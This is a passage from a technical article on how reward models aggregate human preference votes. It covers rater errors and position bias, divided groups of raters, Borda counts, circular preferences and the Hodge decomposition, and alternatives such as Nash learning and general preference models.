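| Ordinary combined votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Without votes the raters were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
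| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Estimated answers only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Estimated answers and weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Across two data sets, two language models and three training methods, the full method improved 32 of 36 results, 15 of them significantly, and made the other four slightly worse. Most of the gain in the table came from the estimated answers.

It is less clear that estimating raters' reliability caused the improvement, because the method also removed more comparisons from training. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for ordinary combining, and so removed about 1,750 more. Removing the unsure votes is a poor control for this because it took out only 4% of individual votes. A better control would drop the same number of comparisons as the method did, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating anyone's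 reliability.

The second data set, HelpSteer2, raises the same doubt because it doesn't record who cast each vote. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of votes as a single rater. The results improved there too, although one position may contain votes from many people. Even in MultiPref, the raters with the lowest reliability estimates were mainly those who had labelled very few comparisons.

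Even without a record of who cast each vote, a program can discount individual votes that strongly contradict the rest, as in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). In one simulation, this method reversed between 27% and 85% of the wrong labels, with the share rising as the errors became more clear-cut, and gave zero weight to at most 0.05% of the correct ones. Errors on close pairs are harder to find this way because a wrong vote looks much like a right one.

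### Errors that lean one way

Suppose 60% of attentive raters prefer B to A, but A always appears first, and 30% of votes go to the first option regardless of content. A then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the votes. Chance typically moves this figure by 5 percentage points with 100 votes and by half a point with 10,000, so collecting more votes only makes us more confident in the wrong answer.

The flip-rate formula fails here because the errors go only one way. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows for this with two rates. If *ε*₀ is the chance that a vote for A turns into one for B, and *ε*₁ the chance of the opposite, A's recorded share is

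(1 − *ε*₀)*p* + *ε*₁(1 − *p*)

In the example *p* is 0.4, *ε*₀ is 0 and *ε*₁ is 0.3, which again gives 58%. Unequal error rates can reverse a majority even when both are well below 50%.

Position bias can be strong. Wu cites a classic experiment in which people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one gave position as a reason. A simple remedy is to show each option first half the time. In the example, A's share then falls to 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 43%, and B wins. The bias now acts as random error, which more votes can average out. If voting is over and the organisers recorded the positions, a model called FactorBT, which Shejole and colleagues describe, can estimate how strongly position affects each rater's choices.

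Shuffling works because a response's position on the screen is unrelated to the response itself. It doesn't help when raters favour long or confident answers, because length and confidence are part of the response. Reliability estimates don't help either if most raters share the bias, because a rater who resists it disagrees with the others and looks unreliable. Errors can also depend on content in many other ways, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a network to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair.

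Removing inconsistent raters can bias the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. About 17% of ratings of such equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

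The researchers then divided the PluriHarms raters into a steadier and a less steady half. The steadier half rated harm 13.2 points higher on average, so dropping the less steady half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. They also simulated majority votes by panels of five and report that filtering changed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their more detailed count is 17 requests when only steadier raters vote and 11 when only less steady ones do.

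The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily the right ones. Raters counted as steady if their scores varied little among requests on the same theme, relative to their usual variation. By that measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 100 looks steadier than someone who scores a worried parent's question differently from a dangerous one. Background and personality predicted steadiness very poorly, so organisers can't use them to recruit steadier people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by steadiness would improve a reward model.

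As a more direct check, they recommend showing each rater some items twice, at least 20 items apart. Repeating 5% of the items would add about $250 to a $5,000 project, and 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough for a usable estimate. This would catch the rater who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, but not one who always prefers the longer answer, because that person gives the same verdict both times.

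## Raters who want different things

Some disagreement would remain even if every rater were careful. In preliminary experiments on breeding images, Lehman and Miikkulainen found that averaging raters' grades worked less well than counting favourites. Many of the interesting images got high grades from some people and low grades from others, so averaging favoured mediocre images that most raters felt lukewarm about. In the main runs, they therefore allocated offspring according to top votes.

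A made-up example shows how far apart the two rules can be. Five raters grade four images from 1 to 5:

| Image | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average | Top votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

Y has the best average. It also wins a majority against every other image, 3 to 2 against X and Z and 4 to 1 against W. But nobody likes it best, so it gets no offspring.

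Y is the best choice if the five raters share an office and need one poster, but X, Z and W are better parents if the raters want to breed images that somebody loves. With nine places in the next generation, X and Z average 3.6 offspring each and W averages 1.8, so the search can develop three styles at once, at least until chance removes one. But the top-vote rule ignores everything below first place, so it treats Y, which is everyone's second choice, the same as an image that everyone hates.

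Averages also give more influence to raters who use the ends of the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of grades at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another.

### One score for a divided group

Suppose the five raters compare every pair of images instead, and a tie counts as half a win for each image. The Bradley-Terry scores are 0.53 for Y, 0 for X and Z, and −0.53 for W. The model predicts that Y will beat X 63% of the time, close to the actual 60%.

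This describes the group well, but the formula has no term for the rater, so it also gives rater 1 a 63% chance of choosing Y, although rater 1 would choose X every time. In this sense the model treats lasting disagreement as noise, and more votes only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise. The standard reward-model loss, as Liu and colleagues present it, also leaves out the rater.

A population can keep X, Z and W without ranking them, but a single score puts them in order and places all three below Y.

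### Pooled votes and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks items by their Borda counts, whatever the hidden differences between raters. An item's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of winning against the other items. In the example, it is 67% for Y, 50% for X and Z, and 33% for W. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate score for each item, unrestricted except for a small penalty on large scores. The result is essentially the win-counting rule for balanced votes, applied to a mixed crowd. A real reward model has limited votes and shared weights, so it will follow the Borda order only roughly.

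The Borda count does not record how strongly people prefer one image to another. If all five raters gave Y a 2 instead of a 4, they would still prefer it to the images they grade 1 and still prefer their favourites to it, so every comparison would come out the same. Y would keep its score of 0.53, but its average grade would fall to 2, below the averages of X and Z.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including the information annoys 80% of users, which takes 1 point from each of them, and gives 20 points to each of the other 20%. Including it gains 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user on average, but 80% of votes go against it, so the reward model learns to give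 higher scores to answers that leave it out.

One remedy is to ask raters how strong their preferences are. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions reward-model losses that use recorded strengths, for instance by giving stronger preferences more weight. Whitfill and Slocum's question about how much a rater would pay also measures strength, though a low-income student might offer less than the grant advice is worth to them.

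Pooled votes sometimes rank items in the same order as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens when the differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind on every item. It fails when some items are more divisive than others. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such votes, even with unlimited data.

Ignoring how strongly raters feel stops people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, which helps because some extreme preferences are dangerous. But raters can still gain by lying. Suppose three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. If each compares every pair, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to like C better than A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first.

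The ranking also depends on which options are compared. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. It estimated how much different groups liked each answer and calculated the Borda order under different mixtures of options. Changing the mixture could change the order on 306 questions and the winner on 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. When every option was equally common, the Borda winner was the second-least enthusiastic answer, which Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The paper inferred these utilities from the share of people giving each answer, using a formula like Bradley-Terry's, so they don't directly measure how much anyone cared.

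### Can votes reveal the groups?

Suppose half the raters prefer long answers and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly. Every comparison splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody cared about length and everyone voted at random. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses this kind of case to prove that one vote per rater can't reveal which groups exist, however many raters there are.

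A 50–50 split has a third possible cause, according to Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. All the raters may find the two responses equally good, or impossible to compare, and pick one only because the form requires it. A developer would want to average out random votes, might offer two real groups different answers, and should perhaps leave a true tie alone. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced votes can't separate these cases, and that two changes to the questions can:

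- Ask some raters the same question twice. Two different raters disagree half the time in all three cases. If the groups are real, though, each rater gives the same answer both times. The difference between the two disagreement rates measures the lasting disagreement.
- Let raters say that they have no preference. This separates true ties from random votes, which repeated questions can't do.

Repeated questions work only if people judge afresh, since someone who remembers their first answer will look more settled than they are. The method also needs many votes. In the simulations, each question had 512 ordinary votes plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with the extra option, while a typical reward-model data set has one vote per pair. The method is therefore more practical for a small sample of prompts than for a whole data set.

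Another solution is to show raters three responses and ask for the best. For example, a long, a medium and a short answer might score 3, 0 and −3 with the half of raters who like length, and −3, 0 and 3 with the other half. Each pair would still split 50–50, just as it would if everyone voted at random. When raters see all three together, the long and short answers each get about 48% of the votes and the medium one gets 5%, whereas random voting would give each a third.

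Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from economics that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of people, scores that are weighted sums of known features, responses that vary enough in those features, and no link between a person's taste and what they see. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result for a fixed list of items. Their model includes correlations, such as whether people who like one item tend to like another. Choices among three items can determine these correlations, which is impossible with pairs alone. The number of three-way rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

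Interactive evolution often collects choices of this kind, since its users pick a favourite from a whole screen. The evidence for language models is still thin. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Training on large amounts of data with the true groups known gave 71% to 77%. Some of the gain from a third option may come from having more data, because choosing the best of three amounts to two comparisons.

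Many votes from the same person can also reveal that person's tastes. In general, the number of varied comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and reward models use thousands of features. If people fall into a handful of types, far fewer comparisons are enough, because the program only has to work out which type each rater belongs to.

### Several acceptable answers

The same person can also find two different responses acceptable. Malaysia's year of independence is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, but some people would answer 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, use this example to argue that a single training target can hide good answers. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt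 had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses overall, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result therefore shows that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones.

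Chua and colleagues also report that response A came top on 57 prompts and C on only 14, although A had majority support on 79 and C on 73. Much of this contrast may come from ties, since 44 prompts had no single winner. The study didn't train a reward model, which would score every response and could give two good ones similar scores. Its more useful lesson is that separate yes-or-no judgements show whether two answers are both acceptable or both unacceptable, which a forced vote between them can't.

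### Reward models for several groups

If the groups differ enough, a developer can train a separate model for each. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with policies, without a reward model, and find the groups during training:

1. Make a rough first division of the raters, and start with one copy of the language model per group.
2. For each rater, calculate how well each copy predicts that person's votes. This gives the probability that the rater belongs to each group.
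3. Retrain every copy, giving more weight to votes from its probable members.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

They tested this on simulated voters based on opinion polls from four countries. Compared with one policy for everyone, the best-matching copy was more accurate for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, with no difference larger than 3 percentage points. The copies separated preferred from rejected answers by wider margins in all four countries. This is a modest improvement for a method that requires training and storing several models. The result can also depend on the first division, and someone still has to decide which copy a new user gets.

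*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computation, to keep a varied set of reward models. The program puts the comparisons in random order and keeps only the candidate models that do best on the first one. It then tests the survivors on each later comparison in turn until one parent is left, and reshuffles the comparisons to pick the next parent. A model that fits a minority's votes can survive when those votes come early, even if its average accuracy is poor. Lehman and Miikkulainen did something similar for divisive images. But a model that happens to fit a few careless votes can survive in the same way.

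A single reward model can instead take information about the user as an extra input. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each user and make both the scores and the policy depend on it. This avoids a fixed list of groups, but the method needs some evidence about each user, so it can do little for new users.

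Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model for everyone but have it give each response a range of scores. In one version, each response has a mean *μ* and a spread *v*, and the chance that A beats B is

Φ((*μ*ᴬ − *μ*ᴮ) / √(*v*ᴬ² + *v*ᴮ²))

where Φ is the bell-curve function from Thurstone's model. They tested the idea on a data set in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. When they trained on only one kind of comparison, differences between responses explained 77% or 89% of the variation in scores. With the two kinds mixed, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that something was missing from the data.

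A cautious developer can then rank responses by the low end of their range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one on 25% of these prompts. Another version of their model, which spreads probability over a fixed set of scores, did so on 32% when they used its average and 13% when they used the low end. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. This looks like a good trade for safety, but ranking by the low end penalises anything divisive. Among the four images, it would choose Y, the opposite of what Lehman and Miikkulainen wanted.

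Protecting the worst-off group has a similar effect. Chidambaram and colleagues measure a group's regret, the amount it loses compared with the policy that suits it best, and train one policy to keep the largest regret small. On the polling data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training. In the image example, this rule would choose Y, because everyone loses 1 point with Y, while three people lose 4 points each with X. But the rule can also let a small group with unusual tastes make the result worse for everyone else. If everyone graded Y 2, the rule would still choose it, because the largest loss would be 3 instead of 4, even though X and Z would have better averages.

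### One policy for everyone

Sometimes a single policy has to serve all users, because the developer can't tell which group a user belongs to or because everyone should get the same standard of truth or safety. Shirali and colleagues argue that such a policy should maximise the average of the groups' scores.

Their argument starts from the arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose group 1 gives response A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, and group 2 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. A rule that picks the response with the highest minimum score chooses B. If we add 10 to both of group 2's scores, the predicted votes stay the same, but the rule now chooses A. The average favours A in both cases. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores are safe from this problem, and equal weight for each person is the natural choice.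 (Regret also avoids it, because the added constant cancels when we compare a group's result with its own best.)

However, nobody can learn this average from anonymous votes. Suppose half the raters favour A by a score gap of 6 and the other half favour B by 2. The average gap is 2 in favour of A, which would give A 88% of the votes. A actually gets 56%, from which an ordinary fit estimates a gap of only 0.23. Linking even two votes to each rater helps, because the pairs show how much the gaps vary between raters. Shirali and colleagues use this variation to correct the formula approximately.

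An exact method that trains the policy directly needs a vote from every group on each pair, and it learns only from the pairs on which all groups agree. The researchers proved that with more than three groups, any such method has to discard the other pairs. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text, an ordinary reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of pairs, while one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. The ordinary model did quite well, and the improvement took many votes because the researchers kept drawing them on each pair until all three groups agreed.

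Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a reward model for each group and average the scores, which uses all the votes but requires knowing the groups. They accept that the weights in this average are a political choice, and that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. Equal weights may not give the groups equal influence. Because random slips shrink score gaps, a group that votes carelessly will count for less in the average than one that cares just as much and votes carefully.

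## Preferences that run in a circle

Scores always put items in an order, whether they describe one rater, one group or everyone, but votes can form a cycle. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can agree with all three results. How to handle a cycle depends on whether it comes from chance, one person's tastes, or a majority vote among people who are each consistent.

### Where cycles come from

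Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and each pair gets one vote. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 12% of the time, so all three happen together 6.4% of the time. The opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, is just as likely, so 12.7% of such sets of votes are circular even though nobody has a circular preference.

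These chance cycles become rare as votes accumulate. With 11 votes on each pair, the majorities form a cycle only 0.3% of the time. If the three items are equally good, however, the rate is 25% whether each pair gets one vote or 11, because each majority is equally likely to favor either item.

The two directions are equally likely whatever the scores, because the Bradley-Terry model multiplies odds along a chain. So if one direction is much more common than the other across many sets of independent votes on the same three items, the votes don't follow the model.

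One careful person can also prefer three things in a circle. Suppose a rater compares answers on three criteria and picks whichever answer is better on more of them:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. If we ask again, we get the same cycle.

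Replacing the three criteria with three people gives the Condorcet paradox of voting theory. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, although every rater has a consistent ranking. Training a separate reward model for each rater would remove this problem, but it would not help with the person who compares criteria, because that person's own preferences run in a circle.

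### Thirty votes and no winner

Suppose raters prefer drawing A to B by 7 votes to 3, B to C by 7 to 3, and C to A by 7 to 3. Each drawing has won ten votes, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Votes of 7,000 to 3,000 in each pair would give the same result.

If the drawings were equal, chance would produce a cycle with at least seven votes on every link only about once in a hundred tries. Yet anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that raters couldn't tell the drawings apart.

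If the same ten people judged all three pairs, we can rule out the Condorcet paradox. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in the cycle, so ten such people would cast at most 20 votes in its direction. There are 21, so at least one person voted in a circle. If different people judged each pair, we can't conclude this from the votes.

### Separating the ranking from the circle

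The Hodge decomposition splits preferences into a part that scores can express and a part that they can't. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. When raters have compared every pair, the calculation is short:

1. Convert each win rate into log-odds. A win rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and log 4 is 1.39.
2. Average each item's log-odds against all the items, counting 0 for the item against itself. This average is the item's score.
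3. For each pair, subtract the difference in scores from the log-odds. The remainder is the circular part.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. The scores for A, B and C are then 0.53, 0 and −0.53.

| Pair | Win rate | Log-odds | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| B over C | 80% | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
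| A over C | 55% | 0.20 | 1.06 | −0.86 |

The circular part helps A against B, B against C, and C against A. It is too weak to create a cycle here, so A still beats C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) uses a similar example to show that preferences can have a circular part and still form an order. When the gaps between neighbours are equal, as they are here, a cycle appears only if the circular part is more than twice that gap. In the 7-to-3 example, the ranking part is zero and the circular part is 0.85 on every link.

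The ranking part averages log-odds, while the Bradley-Terry fit matches expected wins to observed wins, so their scores are close but not identical. In the table's example, A scores 0.53 in the ranking part and 0.49 in the Bradley-Terry fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that, for win-or-lose votes, this difference remains even when every pair is compared equally often.

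The ranking part also doesn't always put the majority's choice first. In the earlier example of a response and its misspelt copy, most raters preferred A to B, but the ranking part puts B first. Bradley-Terry did the same, scoring B 1.53 above the copy and A only 1.07 above it.

For 100 items, the ranking part needs 99 numbers and the circular part needs 4,851, so estimating the circular part without further assumptions would mostly fit noise. Singh and Davidov assume that a few three-item cycles explain the circular part, and search for those cycles. Okahara and colleagues expect the circular part to be near zero unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Both approaches need repeated votes on the same items, which reward-model data rarely contain.

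### Do people have circular preferences?

The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In his main experiment, people chose between five gambles, two at a time. Each person saw every pair 20 times, with other questions in between, and Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it over the other more than half the time. By this definition, some people's preferences seemed to run in a circle.

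In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that the definition confuses changing one's mind with contradicting oneself. They imagine a student who repeatedly asks an adviser to choose between two of three meeting places. The adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, because she picks whichever place is closer to where she taught that day. She teaches in three buildings, and ranking the places by distance from any one of them gives a consistent order.

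If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, even one that changes from day to day, the win rates must satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

The adviser's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. A second adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His rates give 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so he fails, although his choices look more orderly. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations were no more common than the roughly 5% that the statistical test would produce by chance.

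The reanalysis shows that the older evidence for circular preferences was weak, but it doesn't rule them out, because some of them pass the test. For example, someone who followed a cycle in one direction on half the days and in the other direction on the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time, and the sum would be only 0.5.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to produce cycles, starting from cases in which choosing the likelier winner leads in a circle. Suppose portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A pays more than B 67% of the time, B more than C 67% of the time, and C more than A 56% of the time. A broker whose bonus depends on picking whichever of two portfolios pays more should therefore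 choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

They gave 100 students eleven sets of three lotteries and asked about each pair twice, with another task in between. One set worked far better than the rest:

- X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3.
- Y paid £10 for certain.
- Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5.

On this set, 59% of students chose in a circle the first time and 60% the second. The most common pattern was to prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. Random errors around a single ranking could produce cycles at most 25% of the time, and random switching between rankings at most 33%. (Butler and Pogrebna give the second limit as 29.6%, but that counts cycles in only one direction.) The same cycle was repeated by 26% of students, which random switching would produce at most 9% of the time.

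This is good evidence that some people have stable circular preferences. But the researchers chose the lotteries for this purpose, and in the other ten sets the share of circular choices ranged from 4% to 35%. We can't tell from this experiment how often cycles occur when people compare drawings or written answers.

Whether a cycle is irrational hardly matters for a reward model. The adviser's choices are consistent, but a model that gives each meeting place a single score can't predict them. A model that also took the day as an input could predict them perfectly.

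### Cycles in judgements of written answers

The measured rates of circular preferences for language-model responses come mainly from other language models acting as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three models compared long answers to questions. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. Random guessing would produce a cycle in at least 25%.

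Judges could produce cycles at these rates without having circular preferences. If a judge has a true order in mind but reverses each comparison with probability *ε*, the three answers form a cycle with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*). Values of *ε* of about 5%, 14% and 19% would produce the three figures.

The same collection contains 1.3 million human preferences, but they can't be used to measure how often human preferences form cycles. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the data set counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. These preferences can never form a cycle because they all follow a single number. Ordinary reward-model data can't be used either, because it usually has only one comparison per response. To measure the human rate, researchers would have to ask people to compare every pair among at least three responses to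 the same prompt, preferably more than once.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses per prompt. Between 5% and 9% of prompts produced a cycle (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). These figures aren't directly comparable with those for three answers, because four responses can form a cycle in more ways. Random guessing without ties would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts.

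A low cycle rate doesn't mean that a judge is good. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Changing the wording of one judge's instructions lowered its cycle rate from 6.7% of prompts to 2.3%, but also lowered its accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, and a tied pair can't be part of a cycle.

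One method treats cycles as random errors and removes them before training a policy. It finds an order that agrees with most of the votes, drops the votes that contradict it, and scores each response by its remaining wins minus its losses. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the resulting policy scored 52.9%, compared with 51.6% for plain win rates and 52.5% for a ranking from the Hodge decomposition. Results typically varied by about a point between runs, so the benefit over win rates is small and the difference from the Hodge ranking could easily be chance. A large improvement was unlikely because so few prompts have cycles.

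### A theorem about majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. To represent them, the model only has to give the higher score to whichever response in a pair most raters prefer. A cycle makes this impossible because each response in it would need a higher score than the next, and so a higher score than itself. If there are no cycles and no ties, the majorities put all the responses in one order, and any scores in that order work.

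They also proved that cycles become almost certain as responses multiply. In the simplest version, a fixed number of raters, at least three, each rank all *n* responses, and every possible ranking is equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − *c*₁ exp(−*c*₂*n*)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants.

Three raters can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) give a majority cycle. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is above 99%, but the share of triples that are circular stays at 5.6%. Under the theorem, a single cycle anywhere is a failure. Liu, Long and colleagues do not determine how many comparisons the best reward model would get wrong.

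A second version of the theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each rater picks a favourite response with probability proportional to that response's strength, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until none are left. If the strengths stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1.

These cycles, however, arise because the panel of raters is a small sample, and there would be none with unlimited raters. In this ranking model, a randomly chosen person ranks *i* above *j* with probability *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, so a reward model could represent the population's preferences perfectly. A small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance, and adding responses within the same limits creates more near-ties for the panel to get wrong. In the simpler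 version, every pair is an exact tie in the population, so there is no majority preference to represent.

Liu, Long and colleagues' conclusion that reward models are fundamentally unable to capture human preferences seems too strong. A developer wants to know what people in general prefer, and a reward model learns from individual votes by many raters, not from the verdicts of one panel. The theorem does apply to a population whose majority preferences form a cycle, such as one divided equally among the three rankings in the Condorcet paradox. When the researchers divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. Real opinions don't divide at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real prompts produce cycles.

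### Training without a single score

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. As Liu, Long and colleagues describe it, a network reads two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trying to write responses that beat the other's. The goal is to find the policy *π* that does best against its most dangerous opponent *π*′:

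max over *π* of min over *π*′ of P(*π* beats *π*′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 7-to-3 cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time doesn't lose to any other policy on average.

The result is stranger when the margins are unequal. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives answer A 29% of the time, B 14% and C 57%. C gets the largest share because it beats A, even though C wins only 45% of its comparisons with the other two and A wins 65%. Favoring C makes sense in a game, where an opponent could exploit a policy that always chose A. It is less clear why a chatbot user, who faces no opponent, should usually get C.

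Liu, Long and colleagues see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. They proved that it happens only if no response beats all the others by majority. If one does, the equilibrium gives that response every time, even if it wins each comparison by only 51% to 49%. They also proved that such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but this proof relies on the same assumptions about a small panel. Their analysis leaves out the penalty for drifting from the original model, which also keeps some variety in practice.

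A network that reads responses in pairs is slow, since ten responses make 45 pairs, and its prediction can change if we swap the two responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model. It reads each response once and turns it into a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, response *i* has two numbers, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and the log-odds that it beats *j* are

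*a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ

If *b* is 1 for every response, this becomes *a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If we instead treat each response's two numbers as coordinates and space three responses evenly around a circle of radius 1, each one beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time, which is almost exactly the 7-to-3 cycle.

Zhang and colleagues built four sets of circular preferences out of ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted new pairs from these sets with 100% accuracy, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry reward model. This confirms that the model can represent cycles when researchers build them into the data.

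The two-number version places responses on a circle, where each one beats those within the next half turn and loses to the rest. Three evenly spaced responses can't all lie in the half turn after a fourth, so the model can't represent a response that beats all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that using more numbers can't fully remove this limit. For any fixed number of them, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

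Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ + circular part

A General Preference Model supplies the circular part, and a response that beats everything gets a high *r*. This follows the structure of the Hodge decomposition, but the split is only approximate. The circular part is free of any ranking only if its lists of numbers average to zero. In the trained model they didn't, so it probably contains some of the ranking too.

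Huang, Li and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for language models of two sizes.

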